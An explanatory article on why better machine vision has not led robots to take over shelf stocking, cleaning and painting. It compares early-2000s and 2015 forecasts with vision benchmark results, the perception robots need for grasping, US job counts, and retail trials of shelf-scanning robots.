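# Why better machine vision did not quickly automate stocking, cleaning and painting

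## What did forecasters expect machine vision to do?

Machine vision, also called computer vision, is software that extracts information from camera images, such as what objects are present and where. From 2003 on, some forecasters argued that vision was the one important thing robots lacked, and that robots able to see would soon stock shop shelves, clean hotel rooms and paint walls. Machine vision then improved greatly, but in late 2026 people still do most of this work.

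Stocking, cleaning and painting are physical service jobs, meaning paid manual work in places built for people, such as shop aisles and hotel bathrooms. A fenced factory cell, by contrast, is a structured environment, which engineers arrange so that little unexpected happens. Nearly all physical service jobs involve manipulation, which means changing the position or state of objects by touching them, such as by grasping, placing, wiping, opening or folding. For example, finding a wet towel on a bathroom floor is a vision task, while picking it up and hanging a dry one is manipulation.

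Forecasts in this field often blur capability and deployment. A capability is what a system has shown it can do under stated conditions, often in a laboratory, while deployment is regular paid use outside the laboratory. The roboticist Rodney Brooks separated the two when responding to a graphic that appeared to predict a fall in the number of US grounds and maintenance workers from 1 million to 50,000 within 10 to 20 years. He asked how many robots were working in those jobs (deployment) and how many realistic demonstrations anyone had given (capability). His answer to both was zero. The deployment gap is the time between the first demonstration of a capability and its wide use in the work people expected it to change. The capability itself may also take decades to develop. Brooks traces the neural networks (software that learns from examples) that took over image labelling in 2012 back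 to models of neurons from 1943.

### Marshall Brain's forecasts

Marshall Brain, the founder of the website HowStuffWorks, set out the machine vision forecast at length in a series of essays in 2003 and returned to it in 2015. In *Relax, Wage Slaves* (2003), he described automated petrol pumps and supermarket checkouts as the start of a robotic revolution.

In the main essay, *Robotic Nation* (2003), Brain named image processing as one of the key capabilities limiting robots. By this he meant the ability to look at a scene as a person does and detect all the objects in it. He noted that a blind robot can hardly clean a bathroom or drive a car. He expected good vision algorithms to change that: "Suddenly it will be easy for robots to walk around and manipulate objects". He predicted that robots with vision would do all the cleaning in hotels, stores, airports and restaurants, eliminating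 perhaps five million jobs. They would also stack brick, lay tile, paint and put on roofs, eliminating another five million by his estimate. They would "easily stock shelves in stores", where he expected more than ten million people to lose their jobs, though that figure also covers the people who run the tills, take inventory and direct customers.

Brain gave this a timetable, written as a history looking back from the future. In it, the first machines able to see, hear, move and manipulate objects roughly as well as people were leaving the laboratory for the market by 2025. Around 2030 a humanoid robot cost about $10,000, and robots began replacing workers in fast food, then in janitorial and housekeeping work. By 2055 robots stocked and cleaned stores and painted new houses, and more than half of the American workforce was unemployed.

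The companion essay, *Robots-in-2015* (Brain, 2003), gave a much earlier date, expecting Wal-Mart, Target or another large retailer to bring in shelf-stocking robots in 2015. These robots would rely less on vision than the ones in *Robotic Nation*, because the retailer would put bar codes and RFID tags (small radio labels that a machine can read without seeing them) on every shelf and product. A mobile robot could then identify each item and find its exact place, and would need "a relatively simple computer vision system" only for the stacking. Brain thought nearly all the necessary technology existed in 2003. He predicted that the other big chains would have to follow or go out of business, that the transition would take about five years, and that ten million workers would be looking for jobs.

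Brain called vision "the key limiter right now" in *Robotic Nation FAQ*, and expected robots to take about half of US jobs over a decade or two, starting around 2030. In his story *Manna*, robots have had working legs and balance for decades, robotic hands with very fine motor control "were easy to create", and only the vision system is missing. Then a chip company sells a vision module for $8,000, and within a year hundreds of manufacturers are showing prototypes. One of the new robots paints a room in two hours without moving the furniture or spilling any paint. *Manna* is fiction, not a forecast, but Brain also assumed in his essays, less openly, that capable hands would be easy to make.

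Brain repeated the argument twelve years later in *The Second Intelligent Species* (2015). He called the vision systems of the day "fairly primitive", saying that no computer could, for example, name the things in an ordinary farm scene. He described vision as the "one key technology" holding back the automation of millions of jobs. He predicted that once vision systems became affordable and came into real use, tens of millions of Americans would lose their jobs "over the course of a few years". His list adds up to about 40 million jobs, including 15 million in retail, 10 million in manufacturing, 6 million in construction and 2 million in custodial work, as well as the jobs of teachers and drivers.

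In the same chapter, Brain wrote that a robot with a good vision system "and decent dexterity" could easily do a shop worker's tasks (stocking and straightening shelves, unloading trucks, cleaning up spills). He never said when robots would have that dexterity. He also explained that people still fit wiring harnesses in car factories because they "can see and easily handle flexible materials", but he then counted the job among those protected from automation only by the need for vision.

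### The argument and its deadlines

Without the dates and job counts, Brain's case comes down to three premises:

1. Vision is the missing piece. Robots already have the other parts they need, or can easily get them.
2. Researchers will solve vision, because computing power keeps growing and better algorithms will come.
3. Once robots can see, employers will replace people with them within years.

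He based his forecast for solving machine vision partly on Moore's law (the doubling of processor power every 18 to 24 months). He projected that a home computer would run about 10 trillion operations a second in 2020, and that by about 2040 a $1,000 machine would run one quadrillion, his estimate for the human brain. He was less specific about algorithms, predicting significant progress within 20 years.

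Brain's forecast that employers would switch quickly rested on competition and historical parallels. One airline or retailer that cut its labour costs would force its rivals to do the same, and no employer could refuse a robot that paid for itself in months. The Model T went from 10,000 cars in its first year to millions within a few more, and the Web reached most American homes within ten years of the first popular browser. These parallels show how fast a finished product can spread when people want it, but they are little guide to how long engineers need to turn a capability into a finished product. Brain's other favourite comparison, aviation, weakens his case. By his own dates, 44 years separated the Wright brothers' breakthrough from supersonic flight, and non-stop jet service between New York and Paris began only in 1958, 55 years after the first flight.

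Brain gave the least support for his claim that robots lacked only vision. His main evidence in the essays was ASIMO, Honda's walking robot, which was evidence only about walking. Yet his forecast depended on this claim. If vision improves as he expected but the jobs remain, then robots lacked something besides sight, employers switch more slowly than he thought, or both.

His forecasts differ a good deal in how far the calendar has tested them.

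| Forecast | Source | Condition | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A large retailer brings in shelf-stocking robots | Brain, *Robots-in-2015* | Tags on shelves and goods, simple machine vision | 2015 | Expired |
| The other big chains follow | Brain, *Robots-in-2015* | Competition from the first adopter | About 2020 | Expired |
| Machines that see, move and manipulate roughly as people do start to reach the market | Brain, *Robotic Nation* | General vision, cheaper computing | 2025 | Expired |
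| First wave of replacement in fast food, janitorial and housekeeping work | Brain, *Robotic Nation* | Humanoid robots as a commodity, at about $10,000 | Around 2030 | Open |
| More than half of the US workforce unemployed | Brain, *Robotic Nation* | Robots in nearly every ordinary job | 2055 | Open |
| Tens of millions of jobs lost within a few years | Brain, *The Second Intelligent Species* | Affordable vision systems in real use | No date | Depends on when the condition was met |

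The retail forecast is the clearest failure. It specified a year, a kind of company and a task, but people were still stocking the shelves in both 2015 and 2020. The 2025 forecast is harder to score because "roughly equivalent" and "making their way" are vague. Brain was also inconsistent. In the FAQ he put a main wave of replacement about ten years ahead, which would have been 2013 or 2014, but on the same page he had smart robots arriving around 2030. The 2030 date is still more than three years away, so it can't fairly be counted as a miss. The forecast made in 2015 has no date and depends instead on vision becoming cheap and widely used, so anyone who thinks that happened some years ago has to count it as wrong.

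### Frey and Osborne's estimates

In September 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne published *The Future of Employment*, a forecast that became far better known. They scored 702 US occupations by how likely computers, including robots, were to take them over, and put 47 percent of US employment in the high-risk group. Frey and Osborne (2013) differed from Brain on the central point, because they treated perception and manipulation together as a single bottleneck and thought engineers were unlikely to resolve it fully "in the next decade or two".

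Together with a group of machine learning researchers, they hand-labelled the 70 occupations they felt surest about, giving each a 1 if state-of-the-art equipment with enough data could do all of its tasks and a 0 if not. They then described every occupation by nine variables from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database of what jobs require. Three variables represented perception and manipulation: finger dexterity, manual dexterity, and how often the job means working in cramped spaces. The other six covered creative and social skills.

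Frey and Osborne used a Gaussian process classifier to link the variables to the labels. This statistical method gives similar scores to occupations with similar values, without assuming a linear relation. It assigns each occupation a hidden number f, and the formula P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f)) turns f into a probability between 0 and 1. If an occupation resembles none of the labelled ones, its probability moves towards one half, so a middling score can mean that the labels provide little information about that job. Frey and Osborne trained the classifier on half of the labelled occupations and tested it on the rest, repeating this for a hundred random splits. It scored 0.894 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. This shows good agreement with their own labels, but nobody could check whether those labels would prove correct.

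The appendix gives a probability of automation for each of the jobs Brain had written about. It was 0.64 for stock clerks and order fillers, 0.66 for janitors and cleaners, 0.69 for maids and housekeeping cleaners, and 0.75 for construction and maintenance painters. Frey and Osborne counted anything above 0.7 as high risk, so only the painters qualified. Maids scored 0.69 even though they were among the 70 occupations Frey and Osborne had labelled by hand, and their label was 0, not automatable. The model treated these labels as noisy measurements, so the pattern across the other occupations could outweigh any one of them, and here it raised the estimate to just below the high-risk threshold.

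The variables meant to capture the manipulation bottleneck also did little to lower an occupation's risk score. The average level of manual dexterity was 36 in high-risk occupations, 34 in medium-risk ones and 22 in low-risk ones, and finger dexterity followed the same order with smaller differences. One likely reason is that O\*NET grades dexterity by human standards. It rates screwing in a light bulb as low, packing oranges quickly as medium and open-heart surgery as high. A task that is easy for a person, such as making a bed, can still be hard for a machine.

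Frey and Osborne were more cautious about robots in their discussion than their scores suggest. They described solutions for handling objects as unreliable across the many small variations of a task, and noted the difficulty of getting a robot to recognise and correct a mistake such as dropping something. In construction, they expected much of the change to come from prefabrication, which moves tasks into factories where conditions vary less. That is different from building a robot that can paint a bedroom in a house. They also said they did not try to estimate how many jobs would actually disappear. Their scores leave out wages, the price of equipment, regulation and public resistance, and cover "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". Counted from 2013, that period ends between 2023 and 2033, so part of it is still to come. The scores are best read as a judgement about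 future capability, and are a poor guide to the date of deployment.

Frey and Osborne were closer to Brain than they first appear, however. In *The Future of Employment*, slides for a talk in London, Frey (2014) attributed the difficulty of autonomous manipulation "largely" to the difficulty of perception, and allowed that machines might take over some construction, truck-loading and shelf-stacking tasks. On that view, better vision should also have made manipulation easier. By 2023 their emphasis had changed. Fortune (2023), covering the pair's reappraisal of their work, reported that AI still did best in structured environments such as automated warehouses. In the University of Oxford's *Generative AI has potential to disrupt labour markets*, Osborne said a key bottleneck to automating perception and mobility tasks was that "we can't accept mistakes".

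### Expectations in 2015

By 2015, neural networks had begun to do very well at recognising objects in photographs. Jeremy Howard, a machine learning entrepreneur who then ran the medical imaging company Enlitic, gave an interview that June, which the World Economic Forum republished as *How will deep learning change the industrial economy?* He said that computers had been "blind" before and now recognised objects in pictures faster and more accurately than people. He said giving robots sight would "open up a whole massive area", and mentioned self-driving cars and machines that prepare food. He suspected that the technology would have its greatest long-term effect in robotics, because so much of the world's employment relies on human vision.

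In 2015, Howard called machine vision superhuman and Brain called it primitive, but they drew almost the same conclusion about work. Howard was more careful about timing and gave no deadline that could have passed. He said deep learning still lacked access to data and the ability to reason about unexpected things in an image, but he did not mention robot hands.

A few months earlier, users of LessWrong, an online forum with a strong interest in AI, had debated the question in a thread called *Discussion of concrete near-to-middle term trends in AI*. The opening post, by a user named Punoxysm on 8 February 2015, forecast "tremendous advances" in machine vision over the next five to ten years. Punoxysm expected their biggest effect to be laying a foundation for robotics, since good vision libraries would take over part of the hard work of interpreting sensor data. The forecast also relied on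 cheap robot platforms and on progress in motion planning and grasping, so it depended on more developments than Brain's did. Punoxysm thought ten years might be too short for such robots to become ubiquitous.

One commenter replied with what he called anti-predictions. He expected no robot butlers or maids in the next ten years. He thought robots would work acceptably only where people could precisely control the task and the environment, which ruled out robot construction workers. Similarly, he expected any big commercial successes in machine vision to come from avoiding the hard part of the problem, as industrial users already did by controlling the lighting, clutter and camera position.

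Another participant would have been surprised if any of this came true. They argued that machine vision was starting to beat people at many tasks, start-ups were at work, the big technology companies had hired the researchers, and "10 years is plenty" for a technology to reach the market. Most of the exchange that followed was about whether scores on an image-recognition test meant anything for everyday vision, and no one discussed how a robot would make a bed. The closest comment came from a mathematician with long experience of computer input devices, who had often seen something work well 99 percent of the time and be almost unusable because of the last 1 percent.

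One participant in the thread, who worked on a commercial robot, wrote that it could greet guests and take their names but could not yet climb stairs, and was still far from a true butler. Others were puzzled by how little the Roomba, a disc-shaped robot vacuum cleaner, had improved. One had expected vast progress since its launch and still wanted a model that never got stuck on rugs, cords or clothes. A second had just looked at the current models and found the prices, shapes and features almost unchanged from a decade before. The first asked whether such a vacuum was a solved problem with no market at the price or an unsolved problem in robotics, but nobody in the thread could settle the question.

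When the ten years ended in February 2025, people were still cleaning hotel rooms and building houses. The sceptic was right about maids and construction workers, and the man who thought ten years was plenty was wrong. The sceptic's prediction about machine vision was less accurate. A reader later replied that it had not aged well, while the others were "going fairly well".

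## Did machine vision improve as expected?

Brain's forecast required researchers to solve machine vision. The usual evidence that they did is an annual contest based on ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million photographs sorted by what they show. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the contest. The organisers chose 1,000 categories, including "cowboy boot" and many breeds of dog, and gave each photograph one correct label. Teams trained their programs on about 1.2 million labelled photographs, then tested them on 100,000 more whose labels the organisers kept secret. A program could make five guesses per photograph, and its error rate was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong. The extra guesses helped because many photographs show several things but have only one correct label.

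In 2012 a University of Toronto team entered a neural network in the ImageNet image-recognition contest and had an error rate of 16.4 percent, while the next best team had 26.2 percent. Nearly every team used neural networks from then on, and the error rate kept falling.

| Date | System | Five-guess error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Contest winner, older methods | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Contest winner, older methods | 25.8% |
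| 2012 | University of Toronto | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet (Google) | 6.7% |
| 2014 | One trained person, on 1,500 photographs | 5.1% |
| February 2015 | Microsoft, outside the contest | 4.94% |
| December 2015 | ResNet (Microsoft), contest winner | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet, contest winner | 2.25% |

*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported the February 2015 result, and *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reported the ResNet result. The organisers retired the classification contest after 2017, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

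The human error rate of 5.1 percent is less reliable than it looks, because it comes from one person. This annotator practised on 500 photographs and then labelled 1,500 at roughly one a minute, spending several minutes on the hard ones. A second annotator, who had practised on only 100, got 12.0 percent wrong. When Russakovsky and colleagues took the 204 photographs that both people had labelled and counted an answer as right if either person had it, the human error fell to 2.4 percent, against 4.9 percent for GoogLeNet. Microsoft announced in 2015 that its system had overtaken people at classifying the contest's objects, which was true when measured against the 5.1 percent figure. But *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* itself warned that the result did not show machines were better than people at recognising objects in general.

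### What the scores meant

The LessWrong debate of February 2015 centered on this point. The participant who thought ten years was enough cited the error rates of 6.7, 5.1 and 4.94 percent, predicted about 3 percent by the end of the year, and called machine vision "quite nearly a solved problem". He expected computers to beat people at all vision tasks within a few years. The winning error that December was 3.57 percent, close to his forecast. Another user doubted that 3 percent would mean much, because some of the "correct" labels were wrong. That worry was mostly misplaced, since Russakovsky and colleagues found only about 5 wrong labels in their 1,500 photographs.

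The mathematician who had worked on computer input devices raised a stronger objection. He argued that a skilled person's mistakes on this test were hardly failures of vision, while most of the machine's mistakes were. The error analysis by Russakovsky and colleagues supports him. About 37 percent of the human errors came from fine distinctions, such as telling apart similar dogs, and another 24 percent from forgetting that a category was on the list. Of GoogLeNet's errors, about 24 percent came from photographs containing many objects, 21 percent from small or thin objects (the person made no errors of that kind), and 13 percent from photographs with altered colours or contrast. GoogLeNet also had more trouble than the person with odd angles and partly hidden objects.

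Russakovsky and colleagues found that the best systems did worse on man-made objects than on natural ones, and worse on objects with plain surfaces than on textured ones. Among man-made objects, soft ones such as plastic bags were harder to locate than rigid ones. Objects like these are common in shops and hotel bathrooms.

Brooks made a similar case in 2018. He granted that neural networks had brought "fantastic advances" in labelling images, but said the idea that vision was solved was "nowhere near the truth". In his example, a few strips of black and white tape on a stop sign led a vision system for cars to mistake it for a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign. People use the sign's redness, which they judge correctly even in shade or odd light. A network trained only on labels does not reliably learn to do this.

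The optimist was closer to right about object recognition than about vision as a whole. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) gave six leading models 85 problems that require looking at an image repeatedly, such as counting its separate regions. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved 9 (10.6 percent), while three people averaged 96.1 percent. The problems target a known weakness and newer models have come out since July, so the gap may already be smaller, but it still existed eleven years after the prediction. *BabyVision* (2026) also found models consistently weak at basic tasks that children aged 3 to 12 can do, such as following an object by eye or spotting a small difference.

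### The farm-scene test

Brain's example, a farm scene, was harder than ImageNet because a system had to point out the barn, the horse, the man, the man's hat, the grass and a tree, as a five-year-old can. It was also easier in one way, because the system didn't have to tell 120 breeds of dog apart.

Researchers were already close to this when he wrote about it in 2015. Karpathy and Fei-Fei (2014), in *Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions*, trained a network on captioned photographs to write short phrases for separate regions of new ones. Johnson, Karpathy and Fei-Fei (2015), in *DenseCap*, used one network to both find and describe the regions, which took 240 milliseconds per photograph on a single graphics card. In a picture of an elephant, it found and described the trunk and a leg. Given a search for the front wheel of a bus, it found wheels but could not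 distinguish front from back.

The DenseCap network scored only 5.39 on average precision, where 100 would mean finding every region and describing it well. When Johnson and colleagues gave it the correct regions and had it only describe them, it scored 27.03, so finding the regions was a large part of the problem. It would probably have passed Brain's test on a well-chosen farm photograph and failed on many others.

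*Show and Tell* (Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues, 2016) came with free software that writes one sentence about a whole photograph, often accurately. However, a sentence about a man and a horse does not show where either one is. *Mask R-CNN* (He, Gkioxari and colleagues, 2017) introduced a network that outlines each object, at five images a second, and its code was also published. Its main limit was vocabulary. It was tested on COCO, a dataset with 91 kinds of object, and a network trained on that dataset has no label for any other kind.

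Removing that limit took several more years. CLIP, a model trained in 2021 on pairs of images and text, could recognise things from a written description. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) describes how researchers then built the same ability into systems that locate objects. These systems developed rapidly from 2023 and ran in real time by 2024, according to *Promptable Concept Segmentation from Above* (2026).

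The best measured example is Meta's SAM 3 (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025), a model that outlines every object in a picture matching a short phrase such as "yellow school bus". On a test with many thousands of such phrases, it scored 54.1, compared with 72.8 for people and 24.6 for the best earlier system. People scored well below 100 partly because phrases can be ambiguous. For example, "mirror" may or may not include the frame. SAM 3 takes 30 milliseconds to process an image with more than 100 objects on a powerful data-centre chip, and anyone can download it. It does much worse on specialised images. On one collection of these, it scored 15.2 with no extra training and 36.5 after training on ten examples.

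General-purpose models that take both images and text have improved too. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (2026) tested six of them, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. All did well at recognising objects, making fine distinctions, counting and reading text, but their spatial reasoning was less consistent.

Machines could pass the farm test weakly in 2015, fairly well for a fixed list of common objects in 2017, and for almost anything with an everyday name from about 2023.

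### What a robot needs beyond a label

A label is enough to show that a glass is on the shelf, but a robot that has to pick the glass up also needs to know its exact position and orientation, its weight, how soft and slippery it is, where its transparent surfaces are, what is behind it, and whether the gripper has touched it yet. In 2019 the investor Evan Nisselson, whose firm backs visual technology, argued in Axios' *Teaching robots to see — and understand* that better machine vision alone could take industry 85 or 90 percent of the way to lucrative automation. Axios added that this depends on how much variability warehouses and factories can remove.

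Machine vision has become fairly good at estimating an object's position and orientation. Together these take six numbers, three for where the object is and three for how it is turned. *BOP Challenge 2024 on Model-Based and Model-Free 6D Object Pose Estimation* (2025), which covers a regular contest, reported that methods for objects absent from the training data had almost caught up with methods for familiar ones. Some took less than a second per image, which is still too slow for a moving robot. Finding unfamiliar objects in the image remained noticeably harder. The contest also had no entries yet for the tasks that provide no 3D model of the object. This gap matters more for cleaning hotel rooms than for stocking supermarket shelves, because a supermarket could get 3D models of its stock but a hotel can't get them for whatever its guests leave on the floor.

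Glass and polished metal are harder for machine vision. Robots often measure distance with a depth camera or with lidar, which times reflected laser light, and both can measure the distance to whatever is behind a transparent object instead of to the object itself. *Masked Depth Modeling for Spatial Perception* (2026) tested a robot hand on such objects, with 20 attempts each. With raw camera data, the hand grasped a transparent cup 12 times and never grasped a transparent storage box. After a trained network corrected the distances, it grasped the cup 16 times and the box 10 times. In *MIR-Depth* (2026), distance maps from several earlier methods led to planned grasps in which the gripper would have hit the table. A newer method gave cleaner plans for bottles and containers.

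Weight matters because a robot has to choose its first grip force before it touches an object. Too little force lets the object slip, and too much may break it. Yokomizo, Miyanishi and colleagues (2026), in *PhysQuantAgent*, filmed about 300 small household objects and had models estimate their weights. They scored each guess by dividing the smaller of the true and estimated weights by the larger, so an exact guess scores 1 and a guess of 80 grams for a 100-gram object scores 0.8. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.778, and 0.806 when software marked the object. A robot could often allow for an error of that size by gripping a little harder, though the average does not show how bad the worst guesses were.

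Even a good camera cannot measure the weight of a closed can. In *PhysCaP*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a robot arm look for the one empty can among four. Two were sealed, so they were unlikely to be empty, and the robot had to lift the other two to compare them. It chose correctly after about four minutes. The researchers then simulated a similar task with one empty cup and three full ones, and tested three existing models that turn camera images directly into robot movements. The models succeeded in 0, 4 and 23 percent of attempts, compared with the 25 percent expected from picking at random. The system that lifted cups to check them succeeded in 78 percent. Lin and colleagues designed the task so that vision alone could not solve it, but full and empty bottles, cartons and bins are common in cleaning and stocking work.

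Softness, too, can be hard to judge by sight. Two dark avocados looked equally ripe, so the robot had to squeeze them to find the ripe one. It also used force to detect contact. The gripper closed and then opened slightly, and the robot registered a touch if the force dropped.

Models can make useful guesses about physical properties from appearance. *PhysVGGT* (2026) introduced a model that predicts friction, hardness and weight from a single photograph and uses them to work out how hard to grip each part of an object. Such guesses are least reliable when two things look alike but differ inside. Models are also still weak at judging surfaces. In *AppCon-Bench* (2026), people beat all the models at matching materials by appearance, though the larger models mostly did as well as people, or better, when there was no reference to match.

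An image doesn't show what is behind a cereal box, so a robot has to move its camera or the box and look again.

### When good vision became available

Brain was right that researchers would teach machines to name what they see, and his timing was reasonable. He had allowed 20 years, until 2023, for better algorithms, and by 2017 anyone could download code that outlined everyday objects. But he was wrong to treat this ability as most of the perception a robot needs. A system can pass his farm test and still misjudge where a glass is or whether a carton is full.

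The starting date for the deployment gap therefore depends on the job. Stocking shelves mostly involves a known list of products, so 2017 is a fair date, and the gap is almost ten years so far. Cleaning a hotel room means dealing with whatever guests have left there, so 2023 is fairer, and the gap is only about three years. For both dates, "cheap" means free software that runs on a single graphics card, not counting the cost of the robot.

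The choice of starting date also affects how to judge Brain's 2015 forecast of mass job losses, which gave no date. The forecast has failed if counted from 2017 but has a little time left if counted from 2023. Someone who requires vision good enough for handling glassware, soft goods and half-empty containers could argue that the forecast period has barely begun, since the best results with those objects were achieved in laboratories in 2026.

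## How much of this work do machines do today?

Machines do very little stocking, cleaning or painting. In May 2025 US employers had about 6.1 million stockers, janitors, hotel and house cleaners, and painters, 28 percent more than in May 2003, the year of Brain's first essays. Machines now clean some floors and, in some retail chains, check shelves for gaps. People still do nearly all the work that involves picking things up.

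| Occupation | Jobs, May 2003 | Jobs, May 2015 | Jobs, May 2025 | Median hourly pay, 2003 | 2015 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockers and order fillers | 1,576,620 | 1,934,060 | 2,833,810 | $9.38 | $11.17 | $17.95 |
| Janitors and cleaners | 2,064,350 | 2,146,880 | 2,209,760 | $8.85 | $11.27 | $17.71 |
| Maids and housekeeping cleaners | 896,370 | 926,240 | 860,670 | $7.98 | $9.97 | $17.07 |
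| Construction and maintenance painters | 247,880 | 213,330 | 225,190 | $14.12 | $17.59 | $23.75 |

Half of the workers in a job earn less than the median and half earn more. The pay figures are not adjusted for inflation. All the numbers come from the US government's regular survey of employers. The latest are in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), and those for 2015 are in the bureau's *May 2015 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates*. The 2003 figures for cleaning jobs are in *May 2003 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates*, and those for stock clerks and painters are on separate pages, both titled *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2003*.

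### What the job counts can show

Stocking, the job Brain expected robots to take first, grew the most. The number of stockers rose by 47 percent between 2015 and 2025, while all US jobs rose by 13 percent.

Some of that growth may come from a change of definition. The Bureau of Labor Statistics used to class "stock clerks and order fillers" as office workers. It now puts "stockers and order fillers" with the jobs that move materials, and the new definition adds the use of power equipment to fill orders, which may have brought in some warehouse workers. The bureau counted 2,056,030 people under the old definition in May 2018 and 2,210,960 under the new one in May 2020. Even if the new definition explains that whole difference, it accounts for only about a sixth of the growth since 2015. The new category then grew another 28 percent in five years.

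Online shopping probably explains more of it. The category counts people who fill customers' orders together with people who fill shelves. Over the same ten years, the number of retail salespeople fell from 4.6 million to 3.9 million, so some sales work seems to have been replaced by picking and packing orders.

Job counts can't measure automation on their own, mainly because the number of jobs depends on how much work there is as well as on how many hours each piece takes, and robots change only the hours. If a robot scrubber halved the time a shop spent on its floors while the number of shops doubled, total hours would stay the same and the survey would show no change. The count can also fall without robots. The number of paperhangers dropped from 3,020 to 1,570 between 2015 and 2025, though no machine took over hanging wallpaper.

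Labour shortages can also reduce the number of cleaners, and they force employers to pay more. That fits what happened to maids and housekeeping cleaners, whose numbers fell by 7 percent from 2015 to 2025 while their median pay rose by 71 percent, compared with 41 percent for all workers. If robots had been replacing them, their pay would more likely have lagged. But higher minimum wages could also have raised their pay, and hotels that clean rooms less often need fewer people, so these figures don't establish the cause.

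The figures put a rough limit on how many cleaning jobs robots could have replaced. Janitors and maids both became a smaller share of US employment after 2015. If both had kept their 2015 shares, there would have been about 395,000 more janitors and maids in 2025. Even if machines caused that entire shortfall, it would be less than a tenth of the five million cleaning jobs Brain expected robots to eliminate, starting around 2030.

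The same survey recorded large declines in two jobs that software can do. Between 2015 and 2025 the number of data entry keyers fell by 36 percent, from 199,240 to 127,080, and the number of word processors and typists fell by 49 percent. Software may not be the only cause, but there was no similar decline among stockers, cleaners or painters.

The survey leaves out the self-employed and people who work for private households, so it misses painters who work for themselves and cleaners whom families pay directly. It also pools three years of answers. The May 2025 figures include some from November 2022, so robots that reached shops in 2025 would hardly affect them.

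The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of janitors and building cleaners to grow by 2 percent from 2024 to 2034, with about 351,300 openings a year, mostly to replace people who leave. With turnover that high, employers could shift work to machines just by leaving vacancies unfilled, but the projected growth implies that the bureau doesn't expect them to do this on a large scale.

### Robots that check shelves

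Finding empty spaces, misplaced goods and wrong price tags is a part of stocking that depends almost entirely on vision. A robot with wheels and cameras but no hands can do it, so it is the fairest test of Brain's claim that vision was what robots lacked.

Simbe, a San Francisco company, launched a shelf-scanning robot called Tally in 2015. Fortune (2015) reported the company's claim that Tally could cover a small store in about an hour. Simbe estimated that staff with handheld scanners spent around 25 hours a week tracking stock in a smaller shop such as a Walgreens, and 200 or 300 hours in a big Target. Simbe rented out the robot for a monthly fee, which it said was cheaper than paying people for the same work.

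The largest trial used a different robot, made by Bossa Nova Robotics of Pittsburgh. Walmart began rolling it out in 2017. Fortune (2018) described a machine about two metres tall, mostly a tower of sensors, that recorded gaps and wrong price tags in 50 Walmart stores. A clerk still had to restock the shelf. The plans soon grew to at least 300 stores, according to IAPP's *Walmart adding robots to workforce*, which summarised a Wall Street Journal report. The Robot Report said Walmart announced an expansion to 1,000 stores in early 2020.

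In November 2020 Walmart ended its partnership with Bossa Nova. The company's shelf-scanning robots were in about 500 stores by then, according to Fox Business' *Walmart abandons shelf-scanning robots, lets humans do work*, though Fortune (2024) put the number at 600. Bossa Nova, which had raised more than $100 million from investors, laid off half of its staff, struggled to find new customers and shut down at the end of 2023.

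Walmart's public statement said only that the company had learned a lot in five years and would keep testing other technology. The reasons came from unnamed people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, and other outlets repeated them:

- Workers could get similar results, and there was some concern about how shoppers reacted to the robots.
- Walmart had more workers walking the aisles to pack online orders, and they were producing new data on stock problems. ESM, a European supermarket magazine, carried this in a Reuters report.
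- The robots helped, but too little. Robitzki, in *Walmart Is Giving Up on Its Inventory Robots*, quoted what Walmart reportedly told Bossa Nova: "we don't see enough of an improvement".

According to RetailWire's *Will shelf scanning robots put an end to out-of-stocks?* (2021), Walmart found that people could keep the shelves in stock more cheaply than shelf-scanning robots could.

None of these reasons is that the robots couldn't see, though vision may have played some part. One reader of the RetailWire article pointed out that Walmart's aisles are untidy for most of the day, so a robot might report a gap when the item was only misplaced, or pass over a shelf full of the wrong items. But Walmart's reported complaint was that the information wasn't worth enough, and there are good reasons to believe that.

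Spotting an empty shelf helps only if the store can refill it, and better cameras would not change that. Several people in the retail business who commented on the RetailWire article argued that most empty shelves come from bad forecasts or late deliveries, so there is nothing in the back room to put out. Doug Garnett wrote that, apart from fruit and vegetables, he rarely found an empty shelf that the back room could have refilled. Peter Charness expected the robots to "keep passing the same stock-out over and over again".

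There were also cheap alternatives to the robot. Once Walmart was paying people to collect online orders, they could report missing items as they passed the shelves, at almost no extra cost. David Leibowitz, another commenter, suggested using the security cameras many shops already have, since a robot in aisle 2 can't check aisle 10 at the same time.

The Robot Report objected to Walmart's conclusion, arguing that staff might do as well as robots while the pandemic was pushing up online orders, but that this was an unusual time. If so, the case for robots should have improved as conditions returned to normal. But employment of stockers and order fillers has kept rising, which suggests that many of the extra workers stayed. This evidence is weak because the count includes warehouse staff.

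Simbe's estimate that staff in a big store spend 200 to 300 hours a week on checking is hard to reconcile with Walmart's decision not to keep its robots. Those hours equal five to seven full-time jobs, and Walmart's supercenters are big stores, so Walmart would have had a strong reason to keep the robots if they had freed anything like that much time. Either staff spent far fewer hours on checking than Simbe thought, or the robots didn't save most of those hours.

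Other retailers have kept buying shelf scanners. Simbe lists Schnuck Markets as the first grocer to put its Tally robot in every store, in 2021, followed by the warehouse club BJ's, which started in 2022 and later extended it to the whole chain. In October 2025 the Utah grocer Harmons expanded Tally from five stores to 17 (RoboticsTomorrow, *Simbe's Tally Inventory Robot Deployed in Harmons Stores Following Pilot Success*, 2025). A fourth version, which runs for up to 12 hours, launched in January 2026, when The Shelby Report (2026) said that retailers in 10 countries had used the robot. By June the family-owned Nebraska grocer B&R Stores was putting Tally in some of its stores (Retail Technology Innovation Hub, *US grocery retailer B&R Stores introduces Simbe's Tally inventory robot*).

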